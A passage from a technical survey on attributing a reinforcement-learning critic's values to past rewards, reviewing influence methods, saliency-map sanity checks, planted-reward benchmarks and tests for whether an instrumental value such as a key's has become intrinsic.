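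Bootstrapping can supply a useful training signal where there is no reward. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves this for a specially constructed family of tasks, in which even an imperfect value estimate for a later stage provides an informative target for earlier stages with zero reward. A TracIn score would attribute what the critic learned at those earlier stages to steps that had no reward.

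Without bootstrapping, a value can be traced to rewards in fewer steps. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a critic whose usual training target included its own earlier value estimate. The critic soon predicted this target almost perfectly while the actor's training remained unstable, because such a target can be easy to match even when it is far from the actual return. The proposed remedy is to train the critic on the final reward ($\lambda = 1$) while keeping $\lambda = 0.99$ for the actor's advantages.

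But a gradient-based score can mislead even then. Suppose we train A directly on the discounted return of 0.81 in each of three episodes, again with a step size of 0.5. Its value rises to 0.405, 0.6075 and 0.70875. The methods divide the final value as follows:

| Chest payment in episode | Gradient-based score | Leave-one-out | Setting the reward to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.10125 | 0.10125 |
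| 2 | 0.2025 | 0.10125 | 0.2025 |
| 3 | 0.10125 | 0.10125 | 0.405 |
| Total | 0.70875 | 0.30375 | 0.70875 |

The gradient-based score and the ledger both add up to the value of A, but they rank the rewards in opposite orders. The gradient-based score ranks the first reward highest because the estimate started at zero, so that reward changed it the most. The ledger ranks the most recent reward highest because each later update replaced half of the old estimate, which shrank the shares of earlier rewards in the final value.

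### Influential transitions in recorded data

The ledger also has a counterpart in work on evaluating medical treatments. Off-policy evaluation uses data recorded under one policy, such as doctors' past decisions, to estimate how well another policy would do. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues looked for recorded transitions whose removal would greatly change such an estimate, so that experts could check them (*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, 2020).

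One of their methods estimates the value of a state and action by averaging over recorded transitions that began nearby. They prove that these estimates equal a matrix times the column of recorded rewards:

$$\hat{\mathbf q} = \mathbf\Phi\,\mathbf r$$

Each row of $\mathbf\Phi$ gives the weight of every recorded reward in the estimated value of one state and action. Gottesman and colleagues use the matrix to calculate the exact effect of removing a transition without refitting the estimates, but it would also let us divide a value among the recorded rewards. They mention that Munos and Moore earlier defined influence as the change in a value when the reward at a particular state changes, which is closer to what the entries of $\mathbf\Phi$ measure.

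They often found a sequence of transitions in which removing any one had the same effect as removing them all, as with the three updates in the corridor. They therefore show the expert only one transition from the sequence. This works well for finding faulty data, but in a search for the source of a reward it could hide the only transition with a nonzero reward.

The researchers tested the method on intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, using 6,863 transitions from 346 patients. Six transitions each changed the policy's estimated value by more than 5 per cent, and one of these changed it by 29 per cent. In that one, a patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged, but nobody had given any treatment. An intensive-care doctor judged that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless drop. After the researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal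 reading, the transition was no longer influential. Another of the six had a treatment recorded one time step too late.

Influence also depends on the estimation method. In one simulated cancer dataset, the most influential patient histories differed among three versions of another estimator. So a list of influential data explains a particular estimator's output and can't be applied to another critic trained on the same data.

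### Removing an experience or only its penalty

A recent driving experiment shows how much the choice between deleting an update and changing its reward can matter. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a Q-learning agent with a table to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. They logged every update and its step size, so they could replay training exactly. One replay left out all the updates in which something bad happened, such as leaving the road. Another kept these updates but removed their penalties. The table gives the number of test drives, out of 40, that reached the goal:

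| Training stage | Original | Bad experiences removed | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, keeping the bad experiences without their penalties did more harm than removing the experiences entirely. This is probably because the agent also earned rewards for progress, so without the penalty, a step that took the car towards the edge of the road could look good.

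The researchers also traced individual decisions. At one junction, the agent preferred to steer left and brake rather than drive straight on with the throttle, by a margin of 6.14 in action value. In training episode 435, driving straight on from the same state had taken it off the road and earned it a penalty. Removing only that penalty reduced the margin to 0.48. Removing the whole experience changed it to −1.49, so the agent would have driven straight on. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of this total change of 7.63. The other 1.97 comes from the rest of the experience, including the end of the episode, which ruled out any further reward.

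An event can matter even if its own reward is zero. In FrozenLake, a grid game about crossing ice without falling into holes, a fall ends the episode but its reward is already zero, so removing that reward changed nothing. Removing the falls themselves from the training data changed the agent's choice in one state, and its success rate was 7.5 per cent instead of 11.0.

Irfan and colleagues can give exact answers because they have a table and a complete log. But each replay starts from the table that the previous stage produced, so a ledger for one stage would have to treat those starting values as a single untraced amount. Irfan and colleagues also point out that replaying a fixed log doesn't account for how the agent would have explored differently.

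### Estimating influence in a replay buffer

Many deep reinforcement learning methods store past experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Leave-one-out takes especially large amounts of compute here because the buffer grows by about one experience per training iteration. With a million iterations, leaving out each experience in turn would take about a million full training runs, or a trillion iterations.

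Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, avoid retraining by giving each experience a random mask that switches off about half of the network. Training on an experience changes only the half that stays on, so they use the other half to estimate what the network would be like without that experience. In practice, they used one mask for each group of 5,000 experiences. For a simulated humanoid robot, the estimates took less than two days, and they calculated that leave-one-out would have taken about 462 days.

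Bootstrapping is a problem for this method too. The half that never trained on the chest's payment may still have been affected by it, if that half trained on K with a target that included the value of C. The proof that the unused half is unaffected rules out this route by assuming that each half depends almost entirely on its own experience.

Their accuracy test checks whether the half trained on an experience has a smaller temporal-difference error on that experience than the other half does. This was true of more than 90 per cent of experiences in each of the four robot tasks. But the test covers only the direction of an experience's effect on its own prediction, and the value of A depends on a reward two cells away, so the test doesn't settle the question.

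The results suggest that critics retain a lot from early training. Late in training, the oldest experiences had the largest effects on the critic's predictions for those same experiences, while the actor showed no such clear tendency. Old experiences also tended to make the critic's estimates less accurate. In the humanoid task, Hiraoka and colleagues took the two training runs out of ten with the least accurate critics and removed the influence of the most harmful group of experiences. Their measure of the critic's error fell from about 30 to about 20.

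### Replaying the log or collecting new data

If an agent collects its own data, changing one event can change everything that follows. Suppose an agent at a fork tries the right-hand room first and gets a reward of −1, so it goes left in the next episode and gets a reward of 1. If we train the fork's value on these returns with a step size of 0.5, the value goes from 0 to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

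Now suppose the agent learns nothing from the first episode. If we keep the logged second episode, its reward is still 1 and the value ends at 0.5, so the first experience lowered the value by 0.25. If we instead let the agent act again, it has no reason to avoid the right-hand room. It gets another −1 and the value ends at −0.5. By this measure, the first experience raised the value by 0.75.

A similar reversal occurs in Rege's example of opposite signs, a task with two choices and two rounds. The paper also gives a general formula for the difference. For a small change in how much the learner learns from an event,

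$$\text{effect with new data} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{replay effect}\right] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c)$$

Each $c$ is a possible continuation of the log. $F(c)$ is the final quantity of interest after training on $c$, such as the value of the fork, and $\dot Q(c)$ is how fast the probability of $c$ changes as the event gets more weight. A replay leaves out the last term.

More replays don't solve the problem in general, because two environments can have the same probability for every possible continuation, and the same replay effect on each one, but still respond differently to a changed learner. Rege shows that if the learner affects future data only through its actions, and we know how it chooses them, we can reweight the original continuations by how much more or less likely the changed learner would be to take the same actions. Most games meet this condition, but the original learner must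 also have had some chance of producing every continuation that the changed one might. The agent at the fork had no chance of going right again after its penalty, so its data can't show what would have followed if it had.

The two effects are nearly equal if the learning rate is small and the policy always keeps some randomness. The gap then shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

Replaying the log is the right way to find which rewards went into a particular critic's value, because that critic learned only from that log. Collecting new data is better for predicting what the critic would have learned if an event had never happened, and an engineer needs that prediction to prevent a bad value in the next training run.

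### Attribution for PPO agents

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem of changing data by studying one round of PPO training at a time, during which the batch of experience stays fixed. They adapt TracIn to score each record in the batch by its effect on one of two targets. One is the log-probability of a chosen action. The other is a substitute for the policy's return:

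$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\right]$$

This rises when the actor makes actions with positive advantages more likely. The advantages stay fixed at the estimates from the start of the round.

The most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, some good moves had negative advantages and some bad moves had large positive ones. When checked against advantages estimated from many simulated games, the recorded advantages often had the wrong sign and large errors. Since PPO uses the critic to calculate advantages, such records may show where the critic's values are misleading the actor. Repeatedly filtering out harmful records cut the training rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20 to 67 per cent, depending on the task.

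A method limited to one round can't trace a value very far. It could never trace a value from the third episode in the corridor back to the chest reward in the first. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores don't clearly indicate what would have happened without a given record.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the method to several rounds and define the target as a leave-one-out effect. They follow the small change $\Delta$ in the network's weights that results from removing a record. In each later round, it develops from one gradient step to the next as

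$$\Delta^{(j)} = A^{(j)}\Delta^{(j-1)} + B^{(j)}\Delta^{(0)}$$

The matrix $A^{(j)}$ describes how the next gradient step changes the difference. The matrix $B^{(j)}$ describes the effect of the new data that the changed policy would collect, and $\Delta^{(0)}$ is the difference at the start of the round. As with the ledger, working backwards from the target takes less computation because it gives the scores for all records in one pass.

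To test the scores, they removed 100 random sets of 4,096 records, retrained with newly collected data, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. The table gives the rank correlations for two simulated robots, where 1 would be perfect:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the new-data term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
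| RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF is clearly better than TracIn, whose result for Ant is within the margin of error of zero. But correlations of about 0.2 are weak, even for large sets of records and only two rounds of training. They are weak partly because retraining is noisy, which limits how high any method could score. These results don't justify confidence in a score for a single record.

The new-data term made almost no difference for the robots, but it seemed to help in FrozenLake. There, the correlation with measured leave-one-out effects was 0.687 with the term and 0.461 without it, though the lower figure is quite uncertain. This fits the theory that replay works best when learning rates are small, since the learning rate in FrozenLake was 50 times as high as for the robots.

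A record's effect can also change sign over longer periods. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some records that helped the agent steady the craft seemed harmful at first but were beneficial several rounds later. Liu and colleagues also used their scores to filter training data. On average, their agents needed 42.8 per cent less new experience to match ordinary PPO.

### Which methods explain a state's value

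Most of this work was meant to improve agents, so few of the methods measure effects on the value of a particular state:

| Work | Effect measured on | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | value of one state and action, or a policy's average value | as recorded |
| Irfan and colleagues | difference between two action values | as recorded |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | policy's return, or critic's average error | as recorded |
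| Hu and colleagues | probability of an action, or a substitute for return | same round only |
| Liu and colleagues | substitute for return | may change |

A record can affect the return without affecting a given value, and vice versa. For example, after training, a reward may still make up most of the critic's output in a state that the agent no longer visits. Removing that reward would change the output but not the return.

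Some of the methods could easily be adapted to trace a single state's value. For example, Hiraoka and colleagues could compare the values that the two halves of their network give that state, although the reward being traced might still have influenced both halves through bootstrapping.

Redirecting RL-IF would take more work, because its two matrices don't cover changes in the critic's training targets. In the corridor, removing the first chest payment lowers the value of C, which lowers the target for K in the next episode and the target for A in the one after. The gradient step for K treats its target as a fixed number, so $A^{(j)}$ doesn't pass the change from C to K. The actions stay the same, so $B^{(j)}$ doesn't pass it either. The method would therefore give the chest payment no influence on the value of A. It would need another term for how a change in the weights alters later targets,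 which the ledger tracks through $\gamma L(S_{t+1},i)$.

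## Testing attributions where the reward source is known

All of these methods give an answer for any critic, so an answer alone is not evidence that the attribution is right. To score an attribution, a researcher has to know in advance which rewards the value represents, and the surest way to know is to choose those rewards. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes a similar test from neuroscience, in which Jonas and Kording applied the field's standard methods to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor whose design is completely known. Even with unlimited data, the methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not match how the chip works.

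### Why other checks fall short

Neither people's approval nor fluent writing can replace a known answer. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, some participants felt very confident after reading a description of the agent's next action, but they picked the right goal only 20.8 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested explanations of agents in Crafter by working out what each explanation implied the agent would do in edited states, then running the agent to check. One language model's explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14 per cent of the implied actions were correct.

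Correctly predicting the agent's behaviour doesn't show that an attribution is right, because the critic doesn't choose the actions. The agent in the corridor walks forward whether the key or the chest gives the reward, so an attribution to the wrong object could still predict every step.

Two methods can also agree without identifying the source of the reward. For the critic shown a key and a chest, the gradient and the removal map both assigned 1 to the key and 0.7 to the chest, although only the chest gave a reward. Both methods measured the effect of the current view, so their agreement is not evidence of which future reward the critic's value reflects.

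### A test with planted reward sources

A planted reward source is a reward that the experimenter has placed, so that the right attribution is known in advance. We can build a test from the two corridors described earlier, with a circle in place of the key and a square in place of the chest, so that nobody can guess which object ought to give a reward:

1. Build two corridors that look the same. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 as it leaves the square. In the other, it gets 0.9 as it leaves the circle.
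2. Train a critic in each corridor under the same fixed policy of always moving forward. Repeat this with different starting weights to get many pairs of critics.
3. Pick one critic from each pair at random and give it to an analyst who doesn't know which object gives the reward.
4. Ask the analyst to use the method under test to divide the value at the start between the two objects.
5. Compare the answer with the true contributions, $N(s,x)\,r(x)$, calculated from the transition matrix.

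As before, the start is worth 0.81 and the circle 0.9 in both corridors. All of the 0.81 comes from the square in the first corridor and from the circle in the second.

If $c_j$ is the true contribution of object $j$ and $\hat c_j$ is the analyst's answer, we can measure the error as

$$E = \frac{\sum_j |\hat c_j - c_j|}{\sum_j |c_j|}$$

A perfect answer has an error of 0, and giving the whole 0.81 to the wrong object has an error of 2.

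If the analyst sees only the critic's outputs at the start and at the circle, which are the same in both corridors, the analyst has to give the same answer for both. The true credits for the circle and the square are (0, 0.81) in one corridor and (0.81, 0) in the other. These differ by 1.62 in total, so the two errors must add up to at least $1.62/0.81 = 2$. The average error is at least 1, which is also the error of an analyst who gives no credit to anything. An analyst who has to name one object will be right half the time.

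The critic outputs 1 at the square in one corridor and 0 in the other. An analyst who can also run the critic there, and who knows the policy and the transitions, can calculate the rewards exactly and get a perfect score. Better matching can't remove this difference. Since $r = V - \gamma P V$, two corridors with the same policy, transitions and state values would also have the same expected reward in every state. The result therefore means little unless the researcher reports which states and what other information each method could use.

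Trained critics are only approximately right, so the critics from one corridor might have slightly higher outputs at the start, and an analyst could learn to recognize them by this difference. To check for this, the researcher can train a simple classifier on the outputs alone and see whether it beats 50 per cent. The researcher should also leave out critics with large errors, because the true contributions add up to the true value and don't explain a critic's mistakes. With 20 pairs, an analyst who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

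### Controls

An untrained network of the same design can serve as a control, because its weights are random and its output is unrelated to any reward. If a method still consistently favours the object that gives the reward, its result can't come from the critic. Forward simulation with visible rewards would fail this control, because it would identify the right object in every corridor with any critic or without one. An input map may legitimately highlight an object in this test, since a random network's output does depend on what is in view.

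For the shuffled-reward control, we take the log from the corridor where the square gives a reward of 1, move the rewards to random steps and train a critic on the result. Each step has an average reward of 1/3, wherever the agent is. The true value at the start is $\tfrac13(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) \approx 0.90$, and the three cells contribute about 0.33, 0.30 and 0.27. A method that gives all the credit to the square must be relying on the scene or on the analyst's expectations.

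The last control is a decoy, such as a stripe on the wall that always appears beside the square but gives no reward. The critic might respond to the stripe, the square or both, and we can find out by editing each one separately. But nothing in the critic can show which of the two gives the reward. If we rewrote the game so that the stripe gave the reward, the agent would have the same experience, and a critic with the same starting weights would end training with the same weights. A method that uses only the critic, the policy and the transitions should therefore report a tie. If it reliably identifies the right one, it must be using other information. To make the two distinguishable, we would have to show the stripe without the square in some training levels.

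| Variant | Question it tests | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Paired corridors, divided at the start | Future | all the credit goes to the object that gives the reward |
| Paired corridors, with access to every state | Reward function | 1 for leaving the square, or 0.9 for leaving the circle |
| Shuffled rewards | Future | credit spread over all the cells |
| Decoy, with each object edited separately | Input | whichever object changes the output |
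| Critic that starts with the correct values | Training | no reward event gets credit |
| Untrained network | Whether the answer depends on what the critic learned | no consistent preference for the object that gives the reward |

The fifth variant uses the critic whose table an engineer filled in before training. Only a method with access to the training record could distinguish it from a critic whose table started with all zeros.

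### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Versions of these controls already exist for image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps therefore could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

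With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signed attributions stopped correlating with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers changed. Someone judging by eye could have missed the loss of correlation. In a map of a critic, the sign shows whether an object raises or lowers the value, so a researcher should compare signed maps.

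In their other test, which resembles shuffling the rewards, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly permuted labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 per cent of them. The guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses neither a trained network nor training data, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

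A method can pass these tests and still be wrong, because the tests only require the map to change. The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks like this. The design resembles the paired corridors, with labels instead of rewards. Yang (2019) had already compared attributions between pairs of models in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features.

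### Planted cues in photographs

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out a flaw in some earlier tests with planted cues. One test used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and treated the background as the right answer. But they found that a network trained on these pictures could classify them accurately from the animal alone or from the background alone. The background was therefore a decoy in the sense used above, and the test had no known right answer.

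Their solution was to make the original picture useless. They gave photographs of two similar bird species random labels, then added a cue, such as a watermark or a blurred patch, to every picture with one of the labels. A network that ignored the cue would be right half the time on new pictures, so a network with an accuracy above 95 per cent had to be using it. They scored each map by the share of its total attribution that fell inside the region $F$ where the cue could appear:

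$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100 per cent. SHAP, the best of five methods, averaged 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture, where a random map would have scored 40. The maps often worked better when the clue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. This could matter for critics too, since a value may be low because no chest is in view.

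We can use the same trick to create a case where we know the answer to the input question. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a lamp is lit in each level, and the square gives a reward of 1 only when the lamp is lit. Without discounting, a critic that ignores the lamp can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere, which has a mean squared error of 0.25. Any critic with a clearly lower error on new levels must be using the lamp, so a map of that critic should highlight the lamp.

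Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before applying an attribution method to a real model. *AttributionLab* (2023) takes a similar approach in a fully synthetic setting, where the right answer is certain, though the setting may look primitive compared with real data.

### Scoring maps of Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran both kinds of test on reinforcement learning agents, comparing five methods on 1,000 screens from each of four games. In the random-weight test, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black hardly increased this dependence, but measuring the change for the chosen action instead of all actions increased it greatly.

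To test whether the maps found the pixels that mattered, they started with a completely hidden screen and uncovered it bit by bit, in the order given by the map. A good map should make the agent's output recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They scored the action value and the advantage separately, using the action value to stand for the value of the state. In Pac-Man, the results for state value depended heavily on how they hid the pixels:

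| Order of uncovering | Hidden pixels black | Hidden pixels random |
|---|---|---|
| Map made by covering patches in black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Blur map | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The black-patch map scored highest of all the methods when the test hid pixels with black, but worse than a random map when the test hid them with random pixels. Changing the patches to grey raised its score with random pixels to 2.98 but lowered its score with black pixels to about the level of a random map. So this kind of score partly measures whether the map and the test hide pixels in the same way.

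Even a perfect result here would show only which inputs the network relies on, not which rewards are behind the value. Most of the maps regularly highlighted the displayed game score, which Huber and colleagues consider a good indicator of the state's value, but the display itself gives no reward.

Maier and colleagues offer a way to get a more exact answer for Atari games. They rebuilt the console as a program that passes gradients through every step and exactly matches a reference version's memory and screen on 64 games. In principle, a researcher could trace a change in the score to the instructions that caused it. But the gradients come from a smoothed version of the machine, and so far the team has only shown how the joystick affects the screen. They have not used the program to score explanations of a trained agent.

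### Agents trained on different rewards

We found no study that builds known reward sources into paired environments and scores attributions of a trained critic's value against them. Several experiments include part of this design.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The first was rewarded for the normal game score, which favours eating blue ghosts, the second only for power pills, and the third for each step it survived. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and had to name the object that mattered most to its strategy, earning one point for each agent they got right. Those who saw only the original screens averaged 0.8 points out of 3. Those who also saw altered screens, showing what would have made the agent act differently, averaged 1.65 but were no more satisfied. *RACCER* (2023) reports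 a study of the same design using another method to produce altered states.

The later Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues is the closest to the protocol because it had four planted goals and a known chance accuracy. But it scored people's guesses about agents that learn action values, and it didn't match those values across goals. Adapting it to test critic attributions would require training critics, choosing rewards that give similar values at the tested moments, and scoring the attributions directly.

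Kim and colleagues' three Crafter agents also had planted rewards: extra rewards for diamonds, extra rewards for a large inventory, or penalties for attacking monsters. But the benchmark measures faithfulness only by correct predictions of the agent's actions, so an explanation could score well without identifying any reward source. Kim and colleagues' own method tests each claim in an explanation by editing the state and running the agent. It raised the share of correct predictions to 46 per cent, from 20 per cent for the best alternative.

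Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to score explanations by whether they help repair a broken agent. A language model will receive an agent with a planted fault, such as a large treasure whose reward has dropped from 10 to 1.5, along with one explanation method. The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair restores:

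$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

There are no results yet. The language model can read the source code, so it might find the changed reward without any explanation. The plan therefore includes a baseline with no explanation method and a control in which the model receives a description of the fault. Rachum and colleagues expect some methods to do worse than no method because they will point to a real but irrelevant symptom. The paired corridors need the same kind of baseline, in which an analyst has the critic but no attribution method.

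*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) has 1,396 questions, each with a known answer. The questions are about the sources of an agent's actions, such as where it got a particular detail, and none is about a critic's value.

The CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues come closest to testing attributions on an actual critic with a known reward source, because the coin was the only source of reward and the researchers measured its effect on the critic's output. But they had no matching game in which the wall gave the reward, so they could not check whether their gradient maps would have changed with the reward source.

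Ruggeri and colleagues came closest to testing the future question with their Taxi experiment, which compared predicted events with exact probabilities. But it tested forecasts of the agent's future, not explanations of a critic. Yau and colleagues confirmed numerically that their belief maps, multiplied by the rewards, gave the agent's action values, but this checks only the total.

The hidden machines that Allchin built would be convenient for the full test. Because each machine is known, he can work backwards from the end of an episode to calculate the best possible chance of success from every state. A machine with two accepting states would provide two reward sources, and the same kind of calculation, using the trained policy's own action probabilities, would give each source's exact contribution to the value.

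## Detecting an instrumental value that has become intrinsic

In the corridor with the key and the chest, an accurate critic outputs 0.9 for the key's cell only because the chest comes next. The key's value is instrumental. It would be intrinsic if the critic kept it in places where the key leads to nothing. A researcher can measure this by comparing two states without a chest, one in which the agent has the key and one in which it doesn't:

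$$I = \hat V(\text{key, no chest}) - \hat V(\text{no key, no chest})$$

If the value is purely instrumental and the critic is accurate, $I$ is 0. But $I$ may be positive merely because the critic never trained in places with a key but no chest. The claim that the value has become intrinsic therefore also requires $I$ to stay positive after the critic has trained in such places.

### Four premises

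The argument that a critic has come to value the key for itself needs four premises:

1. An attribution method finds value at the key.
2. The later rewards that the critic expects don't account for this value.
3. The value persists after someone cuts the link between the key and the chest.
4. The value guides what the agent does.

The first premise is hard to establish because most methods detect value at the key in any corridor. Removing the key from view lowers the output at A by 0.81 even when the chest gives the whole reward. Only a method that separates the key's own reward from later ones, such as the implied reward, is relevant here. But a small error in the critic can produce an implied reward at the key by accident. Training several critics from different starting weights would help, because accidental errors should differ between them, though any errors they all share would remain.

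The second premise depends on what the critic has learned about the corridor, which may differ from how the corridor works. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching the chest that the critic's estimate reflects, and $r$ the reward it assigns to the key itself. With outputs of 0.9 for K and 1 for C, all we know is that

$$r + 0.9\,p = 0.9$$

A purely instrumental value has $p = 1$ and $r = 0$, and a purely intrinsic one has $p = 0$ and $r = 0.9$. Calculating the implied reward with the real transitions assumes the value is purely instrumental. Letcher and colleagues' method for recovering transitions can't settle which it is, because it requires knowing the rewards, which are in dispute here.

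Crafter offers some evidence on the second premise. An iron pickaxe is useful only for mining diamonds. At the stage of training that Naderi and colleagues tested, the agent made one in 96.6 per cent of episodes but mined a diamond in only 30.5 per cent, so the critic trained on many episodes in which the pickaxe led to no diamond. If the critic had still come to value tools for themselves, a fuller inventory should have raised its output, but late inventories usually lowered it. This counts against a large intrinsic value. A small one could still exist, because making each tool earns a reward of 1 only once. Owning the tool means this reward is gone, and the resulting drop in the critic's output could hide an intrinsic value of 0.3.

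### After the chest stops paying

The third premise fails if the value is merely out of date. If someone empties the chest after training, a frozen critic's values don't change, so the implied reward is still at the chest.

The critic now trains again, at first only in episodes that start in C, until $\hat V(C)$ has fallen almost to 0. K and A get no updates, so $\hat V(K)$ is still 0.9 and the implied reward at the key is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0 = 0.9$. A critic would learn the same values if the key gave a reward of 0.9 and the chest were empty. No calculation that uses only the values, the policy and the transitions can therefore distinguish the stale value from an intrinsic one.

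Further training can. The table continues with full passes through the corridor and a step size of 0.5:

| Stage | Value of A | Value of K | Value of C | Implied reward at A | Implied reward at K | Implied reward at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest still full | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only C corrected | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One full pass | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0 |
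| Two full passes | 0.6075 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Three full passes | 0.405 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.304 | 0.1125 | 0 |

After two passes, the largest implied reward is at A, an empty cell that has never given a reward. If the key really gave a reward of 0.9, the same passes would leave the second row unchanged.

A value can also be partly stale. If the key gives a reward of $r$ during the later training, then after $n$ visits

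$$\hat V(K) = r + (0.9 - r)(1 - \alpha)^n$$

With $r = 0.2$, the value falls to 0.55, then 0.375, then 0.2875, and settles at 0.2. This remaining 0.2 is the key's own reward, and the value that faded was left over from the chest.

A researcher therefore has to report how much correction the critic has had. At a step size of 0.01, the stale value takes 69 visits to halve. Someone who checked after 10 visits would find a value of about 0.81 and could easily call it persistent.

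Building a wall between K and C also cuts the link, but it creates the same confusion immediately. If we use the new transitions, the implied reward at K is 0.9 even for a critic that has had no further training. To find out what a frozen critic learned, we should use the transitions it trained on.

### Where a stale value survives

A critic that keeps training on the true reward tends to lose the key's value in the states it visits, because each visit moves the estimate towards a target that no longer includes the chest's reward. The value can persist in states that these updates don't affect.

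*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how far a correction spreads. The agents first learned a grid world with two exits, one worth 4 and the other 2. The researchers then cut the reward of 4 to 1 and trained the agents only in a small area around that exit, separated from the rest of the grid by a one-way passage. Finally, they let the agents train everywhere and measured how much training each one needed before it headed from the middle of the grid for the exit that was now better.

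An agent that learned a model of the grid and recalculated all its values from that model headed for the right exit immediately. Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, which learn values without a model, lost the equivalent of about 14,900 and 39,500 training steps, respectively. Another agent learned the same kind of model but recalculated only the value of its current state, and lost about 1,700. So an agent's model can be right about a change while its values are still out of date.

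*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) notes that nearly all methods adapt once they can train everywhere again, so the informative measurement is the one taken before then. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a simplified version of the test and stresses that the agent gets no signal that the reward has changed. If the agent trains from a replay buffer, rewards from before the change can keep its values high even in the area it revisits. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adds a version in which the transitions also change, as with the wall in the corridor.

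A stale value can also last a long time in a state that the agent visits constantly. Suppose the agent can wait in K. Each wait gives no reward and leads back to K, so the target is 0.9 times K's own value, and the update is

$$\hat V(K) \leftarrow \left(1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)\right)\hat V(K)$$

With a step size of 0.5, leaving K halves its value, but waiting there lowers it by only 5 per cent. The actor's update also favours waiting over leaving, because the temporal-difference error is −0.09 for waiting and −0.9 for leaving. For a while, the agent could learn to wait beside a useless key, which would help to preserve the value. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would take almost 1,400 waits to halve the value.

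### When the training reward pays for the means

According to *On the origin of the reward function*, an animal acquires a new end when a stimulus's cached value enters its reward function. A standard critic also has cached values, but they don't enter the reward function, because its rewards come from the environment.

Learning rewards from human choices can turn an instrumental value into an intrinsic one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider people who choose between pairs of short action sequences. People often prefer a sequence because of where it leads, but the usual method assumes that they judge only the rewards within it. The researchers prove that if people compare single steps from the same state by where they lead, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

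In the corridor, such a reward function could give rewards of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for A, K and C. A critic trained on it would still assign the key a value of at least 0.9 if the episode ended there. Further training would not remove that value, because the critic would be accurate and the mistake would be in the reward. A researcher therefore has to check the rewards used in training, including any bonuses added to speed up learning, before concluding that an instrumental value has become intrinsic.

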